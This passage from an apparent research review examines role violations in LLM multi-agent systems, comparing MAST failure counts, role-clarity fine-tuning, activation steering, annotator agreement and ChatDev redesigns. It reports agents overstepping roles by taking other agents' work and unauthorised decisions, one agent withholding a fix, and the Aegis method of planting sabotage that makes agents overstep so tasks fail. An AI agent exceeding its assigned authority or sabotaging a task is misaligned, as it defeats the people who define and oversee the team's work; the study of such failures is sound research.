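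The term works by comparing texts as vectors. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between what agent i wrote and the description of role j. A softmax turns each row of these similarities into probabilities that sum to 1, which gives a matrix P. If every agent matched its own role and no other, P would be the identity matrix I. The researchers measure the distance between the two and convert it to a score:

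M = P − I

role clarity = 1 / (1 + ‖M‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The training objective is the usual language-modelling loss plus λ times the average of −log P_ii, so the loss increases as the probability on an agent's own role falls.

Training cut overstepping on SWE-Dev from 46.4% to 8.4% with Qwen and from 43.4% to 0.2% with Llama. The new term contributed little to this drop, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same dialogues without the term brought the rates to 10.6% and 0.0%. The term did raise the role clarity score, to 0.91 and 0.85, but that score is close to what the training was optimising.

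The score may not measure role-keeping at all. Suppose the matrix covers only the CEO and the CPO, and each agent's text resembles both descriptions equally. Then every entry of P is 0.5, every entry of M is 0.5 or −0.5, ‖M‖ is 1 and the score is 0.5. Before training, the scores were 0.53 for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama, about what a measure that can't tell the two roles apart would give. After fine-tuning without the extra term, Llama stopped overstepping entirely, but its score was still only 0.53.

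The gains on the task were small. On SRDD, overstepping with Qwen fell from 81.3% to 15.5%, while the quality score rose from 0.677 to 0.691. With Llama, overstepping fell from 62.3% to zero and quality rose from 0.617 to 0.676. The abstract calls the quality scores task success rates, but quality averages three measures: whether the code is free of placeholders, whether it runs, and how similar its embedding is to the request's. If role failures were a main cause of bad software, removing most of them should have raised quality more.

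Yang and colleagues found larger gains. Their method, activation steering, changes the model's internal state while it writes, and leaves its weights alone. For each role they record the state h at one layer of the model, with and without the role's instructions in the prompt, and average the difference over many tasks to get a vector v that points towards the role. They also train a simple classifier to estimate, from h, the probability p that the agent is overstepping. At each step of generation they replace h with

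h + α · p · v

where α sets the overall strength. The push is strong when the classifier expects the agent to overstep and close to zero otherwise. In the Code Reviewer example, the estimated probability began to rise before the reviewer started writing code.

They compared this with simpler fixes on ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B, using SRDD:

| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality | Tokens used |
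|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 42.67% | 0.7552 | 37,700 |
| One good and one bad example added to the prompt | 25.92% | 0.8125 | 31,900 |
| GPT-4o checks each reply, and the agent rewrites it if needed | 15.25% | 0.8113 | 51,300 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 11.50% | 0.8302 | 26,100 |
| Steering, strength adjusted by p | 7.75% | 0.8383 | 24,300 |
| Steering, fixed strength | 5.92% | 0.8207 | 22,800 |

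Every method beat the original prompts on quality, and all but the GPT-4o check also used fewer tokens. This is the best evidence so far that role failures make a team like ChatDev perform worse, because the model, tasks and workflow are the same in every row.

Still, quality doesn't follow overstepping closely. The GPT-4o check reduced overstepping far more than the two added examples did, but quality was the same. Fixed-strength steering gave the lowest overstepping rate but lower quality than the adjusted version. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower quality to occasional meaningless output when they steered an agent that was already in role. Each fix may also improve the agents in ways unrelated to roles. For instance, examples in a prompt can teach a small model what a good reply looks like.

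They also report that ChatDev tasks with overstepping scored about 21% lower on quality and took 86% longer than tasks without it. That comparison is weaker evidence than the table, since hard tasks could cause long dialogues, bad code and overstepping.

### Why these rates cannot be set beside MAST's 1.5%

It is tempting to put 43% next to 1.5% and conclude that MAST misses nearly all role failures. The numbers measure different things:

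| Source | The rate is a share of | What counts | Models | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues, October 2025 | all failure labels | breaking any responsibility or constraint of the role | mostly GPT-4o and Claude | 1.5% |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | completed conversations | speaking or deciding as the partner would | 22 configurations from four companies | about 5–70% |
| Zhou and colleagues, SWE-Dev | test cases | crossing a role boundary within ten turns | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4%, 43.4% |
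| Yang and colleagues, SRDD | tasks | performing another role's work | Qwen2.5-7B in ChatDev | 42.7% |

The easiest difference to correct for is the denominator, which is runs in one figure and labels in the other. If 43% of the 200 April runs had contained a role violation, the annotator would have given about 85 such labels instead of 3, and the total would have risen from 601 to about 683. Role violations would then make up about 12% of labels, still eight times the published figure.

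Differences in definition probably don't explain the gap. MAST's definition is in some ways broader, since an agent told to write only commented Python would violate its role by writing prose, which Yang and colleagues would not count as overstepping. But their judge was given all the role definitions and had one question to answer, while MAST's annotator had 14, and a narrow question may well turn up more cases.

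That leaves the models, which can be roughly compared using MAST's open-model runs, because these too can be counted by run. With CodeLlama-7B in ChatDev, MAST's annotator found role violations in 45 of 100 runs, almost the same as the 43–46% that the two 2026 studies found on SWE-Dev and SRDD with models of similar size (leaving aside the disputed 81%). This suggests that the annotator detects role violations when small models commit them. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, however, it found them in only 4 of 100 runs, while Yang and colleagues found overstepping in 35.8% of tasks with a Qwen model less than half that size. The larger model may be much better at keeping to its role, or the annotator may miss the less blatant violations that a better model commits.

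This view would be fairly easy to test by running Yang and colleagues' judge prompt on MAST's ChatDev runs with GPT-4o, since the prompt is published and the Berkeley traces are public. If the judge found role failures in a third of the runs, MAST's annotator would be missing most role failures. If it found them in only one or two runs, the high rates would be specific to small models.

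## The view that team design, including roles, is the main thing to fix

Cemri and colleagues blame failures on how the team is organised, and they doubt that better models will be enough to prevent them. On this view, an agent that disobeys its role is one symptom of a badly organised team, and a missing testing step is another. They therefore think roles need attention even if violations are as rare as MAST's counts suggest.

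They "conjecture" that better base models will not be enough to deal with the full taxonomy, which would be true if even one of the 14 failure modes survived. Elsewhere in the March version they go further, writing that many failures arise from interactions between agents rather than from the limitations of individual agents. The first claim is hard to dispute but gives a developer little guidance. The second would justify working on the team before the model, but it needs evidence from comparisons that change either the team or the model and hold the other fixed.

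Other writers have repeated the conjecture without the caution. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes it as something the Berkeley study "finds", and uses it to argue for redundancy and consensus among agents instead of better individual agents.

### The analogy with high-reliability organisations

The organisational argument draws on research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. Cemri and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Perrow (1984) when they compare failing multi-agent systems to capable people in a badly structured organisation, and the management researcher Karlene Roberts (1989) for the more hopeful point that good design can prevent such failures.

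Roberts and Denise Rousseau (1989) listed eight characteristics that these organisations share, and the March version matches failure modes to characteristics of this kind. An agent that oversteps its role violates "extreme hierarchical differentiation", and an agent that fails to ask for clarification undermines "deference to expertise". The March version therefore proposes preventing role violations by enforcing the hierarchy through the orchestration and the role prompts. Cemri and colleagues also treat the match as validation of their taxonomy, because they built the taxonomy from the logs without this theory in mind.

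The match is weak evidence, because they made it afterwards and explained it for only two of the 14 modes. The two principles can also conflict. Deference to expertise, which comes from later work on these organisations rather than the 1989 list, means that whoever knows most about a problem decides, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier's flight deck, a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop flight operations. A team that deferred to expertise would also have wanted the fix that the Navigator did not share in the matplotlib run.

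The analogy also assumes that the individuals are competent, which someone who blames the model would deny. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) accepts that teams of agents often fail in the same ways as human teams, but says these failures can be more common among agents because they think differently from people. It also recommends retesting any agent after a software update, since a new model version can fundamentally change how the whole system behaves.

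Cemri and colleagues left some common LLM failures, such as repeated text, out of the taxonomy because they can occur with a single model call. This is reasonable for a taxonomy of team failures, but it removes some of the clearest model failures from the count, so the remaining failures will look more organisational than the full set. They weren't entirely consistent, since the taxonomy includes disobeying the task and acting against one's own reasoning, which a single agent can also do.

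### The Wordle example

In the October version, Cemri and colleagues argue that when a system ignores a user's request, the fault lies in how the team interprets the specification, and not simply in the model's failure to follow instructions. Their example is Wordle, a puzzle in which the player guesses a five-letter word that changes every day. They asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily word, and it produced a game with a fixed list of words. When they asked more explicitly for a game without a fixed word bank, ChatDev produced a fixed list again, along with new errors.

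The March version describes a ChatDev run on a similar game, which it classifies as inter-agent misalignment. The Programmer went through seven cycles of conversation with the CTO and other roles without updating its initial code, and the finished game had only five simple words. This suggests that a clearer request could fail to help, since apparently nothing made the Programmer act on what the team discussed.

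However, the example doesn't include a test of GPT-4o working alone. If it also writes a fixed list when told not to, the problem isn't the team. The clearer request is also harder than it looks, because without a stored list the program probably needs to get its words from an online dictionary. So the example shows that a more explicit user prompt isn't always enough, but it doesn't show why.

### Two teams on the same model

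The better evidence for the design view is a comparison of ChatDev and MetaGPT, both running on GPT-4o, on 100 programming problems. Cemri and colleagues also ran MetaGPT on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the number of labels in each category and in the individual modes most relevant here.

| Failure | ChatDev, GPT-4o | MetaGPT, GPT-4o | MetaGPT, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
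| Disobey task specification | 89 | 13 | 22 |
| Disobey role specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Step repetition | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| **System design, total** | 118 | 38 | 63 |
| **Inter-agent misalignment, total** | 116 | 47 | 58 |
| Premature termination | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| No or incomplete verification | 10 | 57 | 52 |
| Incorrect verification | 19 | 13 | 16 |
| **Task verification, total** | 30 | 77 | 83 |
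| **All labels** | 264 | 162 | 204 |

With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 68% fewer system-design failures and 60% fewer inter-agent misalignment failures than ChatDev. But it had about 2.6 times as many verification failures (77 versus 30), a difference reported as "1.56 times more".

Cemri and colleagues credit MetaGPT's advantage mostly to its standard operating procedures, the steps for each job that its designers wrote into the agents' prompts. They explain its weakness relative to ChatDev by pointing to ChatDev's separate phases for reviewing and testing code.

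The explanation of the weakness is convincing. Almost all of MetaGPT's extra verification failures are missing or incomplete checks, of which it had 57 against the other team's 10. The number differed nearly sixfold between teams but barely changed when MetaGPT used a different model. Developers decide whether a team has a proper testing phase, so this is a good example of a failure that depends on design.

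Crediting the operating procedures is more speculative. The two teams also differ in topology, roles and how much their agents talk, and annotators have more chances to find a fault in a long conversation. Showing that the procedures were responsible would require deleting them from MetaGPT's prompts, leaving everything else unchanged and rerunning the tasks.

Role violations don't explain the gap either. Cemri and colleagues compare percentages for whole categories, which don't separate roles from other system-design problems, but the counts for single failure modes do. ChatDev had 80 more system-design labels than MetaGPT, and disobeying the task accounted for 76 of the difference, while disobeying a role accounted for one. Better role specifications might still have helped ChatDev's agents follow the user's request, but that wouldn't show up in the count of role violations.

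A system with fewer labelled failures also doesn't necessarily produce more working programs. In the October version, MetaGPT succeeds on 40% of the earlier set of 30 problems and ChatDev on 33%, a difference of two problems. In the March version, which used 32 problems, the gap was much wider, at 66% and 25%. Both sets differ from the 100 problems in the table, so these success rates can't show how much MetaGPT gained from having fewer labelled failures.

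### Two models in the same team

The last two columns of the table compare the same team running on different models. MetaGPT had 39% fewer system-design failures with GPT-4o than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cemri and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be better at following instructions, or at some of the social reasoning that teamwork requires. The difference is some evidence for the opposing view, that the failures are limits of the model.

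The difference in system-design failures, 38 against 63, is probably too large to be chance, but with counts this small the difference in inter-agent misalignment, 47 against 58, could easily be. The two models did about equally well on verification, which fits the idea that MetaGPT's weakness there comes from its design.

The 39% difference between models and the 68% difference between teams depend on which pairs the researchers chose, so comparing them doesn't show that the team matters more than the model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are both large commercial models, while ChatDev and MetaGPT are organised very differently. A less evenly matched pair of models gives the opposite impression, since ChatDev had about eight labels per run on CodeLlama-7B but fewer than three on GPT-4o.

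The models are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and both companies have since released several generations of stronger models. The comparison shows that the choice of model mattered in early 2025, but not which failures remain with current models. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the model and the architecture both shape the failures, and that improvement probably requires work on both.

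### The case that the model is the limit

Some failures that look organisational happen because the model can't do what the team's design requires. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for testing multi-agent methods, includes an analysis of AgentVerse, a system that starts by having a model recruit a team in a prescribed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors made up 53% of AgentVerse's failures on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, and 57% on a set of maths problems. A stronger model would presumably get the format right more often, but a developer could also have chosen a more forgiving format, so the design is partly at fault too.

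A more general argument is that developers used teams to work around weaknesses that newer models no longer have, such as poor memory over long tasks. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* reports that the advantage of teams over single agents shrinks as models improve. If so, time spent perfecting a team's roles may be wasted, because the next model could do the job alone.

Two studies from 2026 examine whether team structure adds much. One of them, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts. Both had the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning before it answers. Across three model families and five kinds of team, the single agent matched or beat the teams unless it could no longer use its context well. The researchers think extra computation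 and context explain many of the gains that others had credited to teams.

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tests a different replacement by turning each team into one agent that selects skills from a library as needed. On maths, coding and question-answering benchmarks, this agent was about as accurate as the team, used 54% fewer tokens and took half the time. This suggests that a specialist's instructions can be useful without a separate agent to carry them out.

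These results count against elaborate teams, but they don't straightforwardly support the model view. When a single agent beats a team that uses the same model and budget, the team's structure must have made performance worse. That is a design failure, though a developer would fix it by removing roles instead of writing better ones.

Recent work in embodied AI, where agents act in a physical or simulated world, supports designing the hierarchy with care. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) tests three versions of a hierarchical method called ORCH. Teams succeeded 53.1% of the time with a hierarchy designed by human experts, 42.2% with one generated by an LLM and checked by a critic, and 35.2% with one generated by an LLM without a critic. Four baseline methods succeeded 7–14% of the time.

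Comparing the three ORCH versions with each other is more informative than comparing them with the baselines, because the source of the hierarchy changes while the method stays the same. Failures in allocating tasks rose from 8.4% with the experts' hierarchy to 21.0% with the generated one and 29.6% without the critic. Allocating tasks is close to the purpose of a role specification, so this is better evidence than MAST's comparisons that the quality of the division of labour matters, though it doesn't show that agents disobeyed their roles less often.

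### Evidence that would separate design from model

The simplest improvement would be to add ChatDev on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the Berkeley comparison, whose charts already cover ChatDev on GPT-4o and MetaGPT on both models. One could then see whether the gap between the teams depends on the model. The open-model runs give a rough hint, if the tasks were comparable. MetaGPT had about one fewer label per run than ChatDev on GPT-4o and on Qwen, and about two fewer on CodeLlama.

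A proper test would run several teams on several generations of models, keep the tasks and token budgets the same, and repeat the runs. If the design view is right, some gaps between teams should persist as the models improve. If a strong model tests its code without being told to, MetaGPT's verification problem should mostly disappear, which would support the model view. Running a single agent on each model would show whether the teams were helping at all.

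To isolate roles, such an experiment would still need a condition that changed only the role specifications, not the topology, operating procedures or testing phase. It would also have to measure task success alongside the labels. Cemri and colleagues changed prompts and topology while keeping the model fixed, which is closer to this test than comparing two finished products, but their new prompts changed more than the roles.

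*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes another test: predicting a team's failures from its configuration before running it. In its case studies on prediction markets, a team whose agents criticised each other talked a correct minority out of its view, while a sequential pipeline reached a confident estimate because later stages didn't check the earlier evidence. The researchers think such predictions look feasible, but they map only three cases to MAST, and one of them doesn't fit cleanly into any single mode. If such predictions still held after someone swapped the model, that would be strong evidence for the design view.

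## What other annotated studies count

Researchers have published several more sets of labelled agent failures since MAST, but none yet provides a good second count of role violations, which would help settle how common they are. Studies that looked specifically for agents overstepping their roles, such as those by Zhou and colleagues and Yang and colleagues on small models, found a lot of it. Studies of failure in general either have no label for role violations, or have one and don't report how often they used it.

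### Newer models on IT-Bench

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of MAST on newer models. IBM Research and the Berkeley group behind MAST used it to label 310 traces from IT-Bench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks. In these traces, an agent built with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, plays a site reliability engineer who must find out why an online service has broken down. The agent ran on Google's Gemini-3-Flash in 100 traces, and on two open models, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, in 105 traces each.

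Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini-3-Flash also did by far the best on the tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B did the worst. This fits the Berkeley group's open-model runs, where the weakest model had the most kinds of failure at once.

The article's text never mentions role violation, although it says system-design failures stem from an agent's "architecture and role definition". It discusses nine of the 14 modes, leaving out role violation, conversation reset, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and missing verification. Withholding information and ignoring input both require a second agent, and these traces seem to come from one agent working with tools. Such an agent can still break its role, but there is no other agent whose job it could take over.

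The nearest case is Kimi-K2, with about a quarter of its failed runs labeled as derailment. After a minor tool error, it often dropped the incident and started debugging its own scripts. That could reasonably count as abandoning its role as an engineer, so some of these runs may be role violations recorded as derailment. The article doesn't report who or what assigned the labels, or how well annotators agreed.

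Sebin and colleagues check whether each failure mode is more common in failed runs than in successful ones, a comparison that would be worth making for disobeyed roles too. Step repetition was mostly harmless, appearing in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, since checking a metric again is part of the job. Incorrect verification was 52% more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. The article's verdicts are a bit inconsistent, though. It presents incorrect verification as the most prominent "fatal" flaw, but later lists it among the failures an agent can recover from.

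### Reusing the Berkeley traces

Two other 2026 studies use the traces and labels that the Berkeley group released. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) wanted to turn failures into test questions about theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or wants. From the runs labeled with inter-agent misalignment, they kept those where one agent had an identifiable role, belief or intention, another agent acted without taking it into account, and the log showed what the second agent should have done instead. In one of these runs, a supervisor worked with an account password when the Spotify agent needed an access token.

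Only 39 of the 242 coded runs were usable as questions. The first author and their supervisor independently sorted 18 runs and agreed on 17 (kappa 0.92), but this measures agreement on whether a run makes a good question, not on any failure label. Training a small model on the 39 questions barely changed its weights, so the result doesn't show whether such training helps.

ToMAS can't count role violations, because it selects runs by modes 2.1 to 2.6 and role violation is mode 1.2. Ishfaq and Melo do mention roles when they describe misalignment as a failure to track other agents' "roles, knowledge, or intentions", but misunderstanding a partner's role is a different mistake from disobeying one's own. The first can lead to the second, as when a programmer agent starts testing because it thinks nobody is assigned to do it.

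Ishfaq and Melo's initial inventory of 423 runs included 258 maths runs on AG2, in which an assistant talks to a proxy that only executes code. They excluded these runs because the proxy has no beliefs that the assistant could misread. The proxy also has hardly any job that the assistant could take over, so including these runs lowers the rate of role violations in MAST, where they make up about 16% of the 1,642 runs.

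*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 851 of the Berkeley traces, from ChatDev, MetaGPT and Magentic-One, to test whether an LLM judge diagnoses failures better when it knows the team's topology. It associates role violations with decentralised teams, where agents of equal rank wait for each other or get confused about who does what. None of the 851 runs is decentralised, so if the association holds, MAST's count may be low partly because of the teams it covers.

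The evidence for this is thin, however. Their decentralised runs come from two extra sets in which the researchers injected faults into all or most runs, so the mix of failures partly reflects those faults. They also assign role violations to code 2.1, which in MAST means conversation reset, and they don't report a count.

Their results are more useful for checking whether a new judge can reproduce the published labels. They use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and average it over the 14 modes so that rare modes count as much as common ones. Against the original labels, GPT-5.4 scored 0.363 with MAST's judging prompt, 0.372 with their own prompt, and 0.399 with their own prompt plus the correct topology.

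A rare mode can have a low F1 score even if the judge is nearly always right. Suppose 10 of the 851 runs contain a role violation, and the judge finds 5 of them and wrongly flags 15 other runs. It is right about 831 runs, or 97.6%, but its F1 score is only 0.33. Liu and colleagues note that several modes have fewer than 20 positive examples in this set.

A low score doesn't show which side is wrong, because the original labels also came from a model. Liu and colleagues independently relabelled 200 of the traces, which could have helped settle this, but they don't say whether people did the relabelling or how often the new labels matched the old ones.

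### Planting role violations on purpose

Researchers can avoid some of the labelling problems by causing the failures themselves. In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took tasks that a team of agents had solved, sabotaged one or more of the agents, and kept the runs that then failed. A language model, following instructions based on MAST's 14 failure modes, altered what an agent read or replaced what it wrote. The researchers therefore know which agent went wrong, and how, without reading the logs. The dataset has 9,533 failed runs from six systems, with 24,843 planted errors.

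Role violations make up 1,824 of these planted errors, or 7.3%. This share doesn't measure how often agents break their roles without planted errors, because the researchers chose which errors to plant. Each of the 14 modes has between 1,513 and 2,310 errors, compared with about 1,775 if they were split evenly.

The dataset provides some of the best evidence that people can recognise role violations. Three experts, who didn't know which errors had been planted, read 100 of the runs and assigned one of the 14 modes to each as its root cause. Their agreement with each other was 0.85 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, and their agreement with the planted labels was 0.81. If the sample had the same mix of modes as the whole dataset, about seven of the 100 runs were role violations, whereas the human agreement study for MAST may have included none.

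But the planted violations were blatant. The instruction was to make the agent "MASSIVELY overstep its defined role", take unauthorised decisions and assume authority it didn't have. An expert would find that much easier to spot than a CPO who settles one product decision without asking.

We also can't conclude that role violations made these runs fail. The sabotage prompts called for the task to fail whatever the failure mode, so a role violation always came with pressure to get the answer wrong. Kong and colleagues then discarded the sabotaged runs that succeeded anyway. They report how often sabotage worked in each system, from 34.1% in DyLAN, whose team structure changes as it works, to 76.5% in a team of debating agents. The failure rate for role violations alone, without the demand for a wrong answer, would show how much overstepping a team can tolerate.

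### Naming the agent and the step

Who&When, the dataset in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), records the agent responsible for each failure, the step where it went wrong, and the reason in plain language. It does not sort failures into types. It covers 184 failures by 127 systems on questions that require things like web searches. One of the systems is Magentic-One, and an algorithm generated the other 126, each for a single question.

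They blame the agent that made the decisive error, defined as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(i,t) be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected. The error is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several errors qualify, the earliest one gets the blame.

Three experts made these judgements from the logs, spending about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. At that pace, relabelling all 1,642 MAST runs would take about 750 hours. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their own annotations before they discussed them.

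Language models did much worse than the experts. Giving GPT-4o the whole log at once was the best method for finding the right agent, and it worked 53.5% of the time. GPT-4o was best at finding the right step when it saw the log one step at a time, but even then it succeeded only 14.2% of the time. With the whole log, it named the right step in the algorithm-generated teams less often than random guessing would have.

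GPT-4o is an old model, and newer tools do better. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, convert the log into a graph of reasoning steps and actions, then check it for specific kinds of failure. This method still reached at most 34.5% when locating failures in the Magentic-One logs. On their own dataset of planted failures, where a judge also has to name the failure type, GPT-5.1 alone was right 18.15% of the time.

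A run from Who&When shows how these difficulties affect role labels. A team of agents had to compare the price of an annual pass with that of separate tickets. Its pricing expert supplied wrong prices, which the budgeting expert then used. Kong and colleagues describe the pricing expert as "violating its core responsibility". The model they trained attributed the failure to the right agent, but for skipping a verification step. Gemini-2.5-Pro attributed it to a different agent, for adding redundant steps, and GPT-4o-mini detected no error.

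A pricing expert that gets the prices wrong probably hasn't disobeyed its role. MAST's definition covers an agent's responsibilities as well as its limits, so one could stretch it to include this case. But then almost any mistake by a specialist would be a role violation, and developers would learn nothing about roles from the label. Yang and colleagues' definition of overstepping is narrower and easier to check.

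Labeling a role violation requires less of an annotator, in one respect, than Who&When does. The annotator only has to compare a message with the sender's instructions, and needn't know whether correcting it would have saved the run. So the 14.2% doesn't show that role labels are mostly wrong. Claiming that role violations caused a certain share of failures is harder, because the annotator then has to get the agent, the step and the type of error all right.

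Models are especially bad at correctly naming both the agent at fault and the type of error. On a test set of errors that Kong and colleagues planted, the best model without fine-tuning, OpenAI's o3, had an F1 score of 40.3% for the agent alone but 7.9% for the agent and error type together. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the dataset raised the combined score to 16.6%, which is still too low to trust a single verdict.

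Totals can be more reliable than verdicts on individual failures. In the Magentic-One logs, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as the experts did. The totals agree because the browsing agent fails often, and they probably wouldn't be reliable for a label as rare as role violation.

Who&When could still provide a modest count of role violations. It includes each agent's system prompt for the algorithm-generated teams, so an annotator could check whether the blamed agent was doing another agent's job at the blamed step. These teams account for only 126 logs, none longer than ten steps.

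### Taxonomies without a role label

Many other recent taxonomies have no category for roles. Bi and colleagues list ten failure modes, based on their own reading of failed runs and on earlier schemes, including MAST. The modes include repeating steps, stopping too early and acting against one's own reasoning. None covers role violation, although their graph records the agent's role at each step. The closest is "instruction unfollowing".

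*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* sorts failures into six broad categories, and the closest to disobeyed roles is coordination or orchestration. TRAIL has 148 traces with 841 expert-labelled errors, according to Kong and colleagues, and divides them into errors of reasoning, of execution, and of planning and coordination. AgentErrorTaxonomy, also from 2025, sorts failures by the part of a single agent that went wrong, such as its memory or planning.

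The table sets these studies beside the ones that did count role violations.

| Result | Study | Runs | Labelled by | Agreement | Frequency of role violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted, few | Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 runs of seven systems | o1 | Kappa 0.77 with people, all modes pooled | 1.5% of labels |
| Counted, many | Cemri and colleagues, weakest model | 100 ChatDev runs on CodeLlama-7B | o1 | As above | 45% of runs |
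| Counted, many | Yang and colleagues | 1,200 ChatDev tasks on Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | 96–100% with people | 42.7% of tasks |
| Counted, many | Shekkizhar and colleagues | Over 2,500 two-agent conversations | GPT-4o | Kappa 0.82 with people | About 5–70%, depending on model and setting |
| Planted | Kong and colleagues | 9,533 sabotaged runs of six systems | Known from the sabotage | Kappa 0.81 with people | 7.3% of errors, by design |
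| Label, no count | Sebin and colleagues | 310 IT-Bench runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not reported |
| Label, no count | Liu and colleagues | 851 MAST runs and 1,369 others | MAST's annotator; partly known from injected faults | F1 up to 0.399 for GPT-5.4 | Not reported |
| No label | Ishfaq and Melo | 242 misaligned MAST runs | Two people, on a sample of 18 | Kappa 0.92 on usability | None |
| No label | Zhang and colleagues | 184 failures of 127 systems | Three experts | Consensus after discussion | None |
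| No label | Bi and colleagues | Sabotaged runs of three agent systems | Known from the sabotage | Not applicable | None |

It's tempting to treat the last three rows as further evidence that role violations are rare. But a taxonomy can lack a role category for reasons unrelated to how often agents break their roles:

- **A broader category covers it.** A role specification is a set of instructions, so an annotator with a label for ignored instructions will probably use that. *AgentRx* (2026) has a category for agents that ignore directions or the agreed plan, and a reviewer that rewrites the code would fit there.
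- **Each run gets only one label.** AgentRx labels only the critical step, with a single category. A role violation that merely made things worse would never appear in its counts.
- **The researchers kept only common failures.** *Repair or Resample?* (2026) retains only MAST's four most prevalent patterns, so it can't serve as independent evidence that the others are rare.
- **Similar categories were merged.** Albayaydh and colleagues began with over sixty categories from 27 papers, including MAST's 14, and ended with six clusters. Only two of the papers were mainly about coordination between agents.

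Albayaydh and colleagues have no category for roles, but they mention roles when they explain why agents fail to coordinate, and suggest that describing roles in ordinary language is part of the problem.

The missing labels are still weak evidence that role violations are rare, at least in the runs these researchers read. Bi and colleagues knew MAST's list and had studied failed runs of their own. If agents had regularly done each other's jobs in those runs, the researchers would probably have kept a category for it.

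These taxonomies also have no label for an agent that keeps to its role too strictly. Liu and colleagues cite work finding that agents that adhere rigidly to specialised roles can split into isolated groups and create bottlenecks. The Navigator in the matplotlib run may have been keeping too strictly to its role when it didn't share its fix, but an annotator could label this only as withholding information.

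## Whether the Berkeley prompt and topology fixes helped, and whether roles were the reason

Labels on finished runs cannot show whether better roles would have prevented the failures. Cemri and colleagues also changed the prompts or the topology of ChatDev and the AG2 maths team and ran the same tasks again. Both systems scored higher after every change. ChatDev's gains are small enough to be due to chance. Most of AG2's gains look real, but the largest came from an instruction to check the answer, which has little to do with roles.

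### The changes to ChatDev

The researchers built two modified versions of ChatDev. In one, they rewrote the role prompts to enforce the hierarchy and keep agents to their roles. The CPO had ended discussions with the CEO before they had dealt with all of the user's constraints, so the researchers allowed only the superior agent to end a conversation. They also told the verifying agents to focus on the edge cases of the particular task, which ChatDev's verifier had neglected. In a run meant to produce a chess game, for example, it only checked that the code compiled, and never ran the program or compared it with the rules of chess.

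The other version changes ChatDev's topology. ChatDev normally goes through its phases once and stops. In the new version, the work can go back for another round, and the process ends only when the CTO confirms that the program satisfies all the reviews or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The prompt and topology fixes overlap. Topology includes who may end a conversation, so the rule about superiors changes the topology, even though the researchers count it as part of the role prompts. The loop also changes the CTO's role, because it gives the CTO a new power to approve or refuse the finished program.

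### The ChatDev results

The researchers tested ChatDev on two benchmarks. ProgramDev (called ProgramDev-v0 in later versions of the paper) is the researchers' own set of 32 tasks, ranging from a BMI calculator to a two-player chess game. HumanEval is an OpenAI benchmark of 164 short Python functions. The table gives the published success rates, with the number of solved tasks they imply in brackets.

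| Version of ChatDev | ProgramDev (32 tasks) | HumanEval (164 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% (8) | 89.6% (147) |
| Rewritten role prompts | 34.4% (11) | 90.3% (148) |
| Loop that ends with the CTO's approval | 40.6% (13) | 91.5% (150) |

On ProgramDev, the version with rewritten prompts solved three more tasks than the original, and the version with the loop solved five more than the original. If the looped version kept the rewritten prompts, the loop itself added only two.

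Fisher's exact test estimates how often a gap this wide would appear if a change had no effect. The original and the looped version solved 21 tasks between them in 64 attempts. If those 21 successes were scattered at random over the 64 attempts, the chance that exactly k of them would fall to the original version is

P(k) = C(32, k) · C(32, 21 − k) / C(64, 21)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the chances of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 13, in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.29. The same calculation for the rewritten prompts (8 against 11) gives about 0.58. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a result statistically significant.

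The original and changed versions attempted the same 32 tasks, so a test that compares them task by task would be more sensitive. The published table gives only totals, but these are enough to calculate the lowest possible p-value for each change. If the rewritten prompts solved three new tasks and lost none that the original had solved, the exact p-value would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. For the loop, with five new tasks and none lost, it would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06. So neither change could have reached the usual 0.05 threshold on this test.

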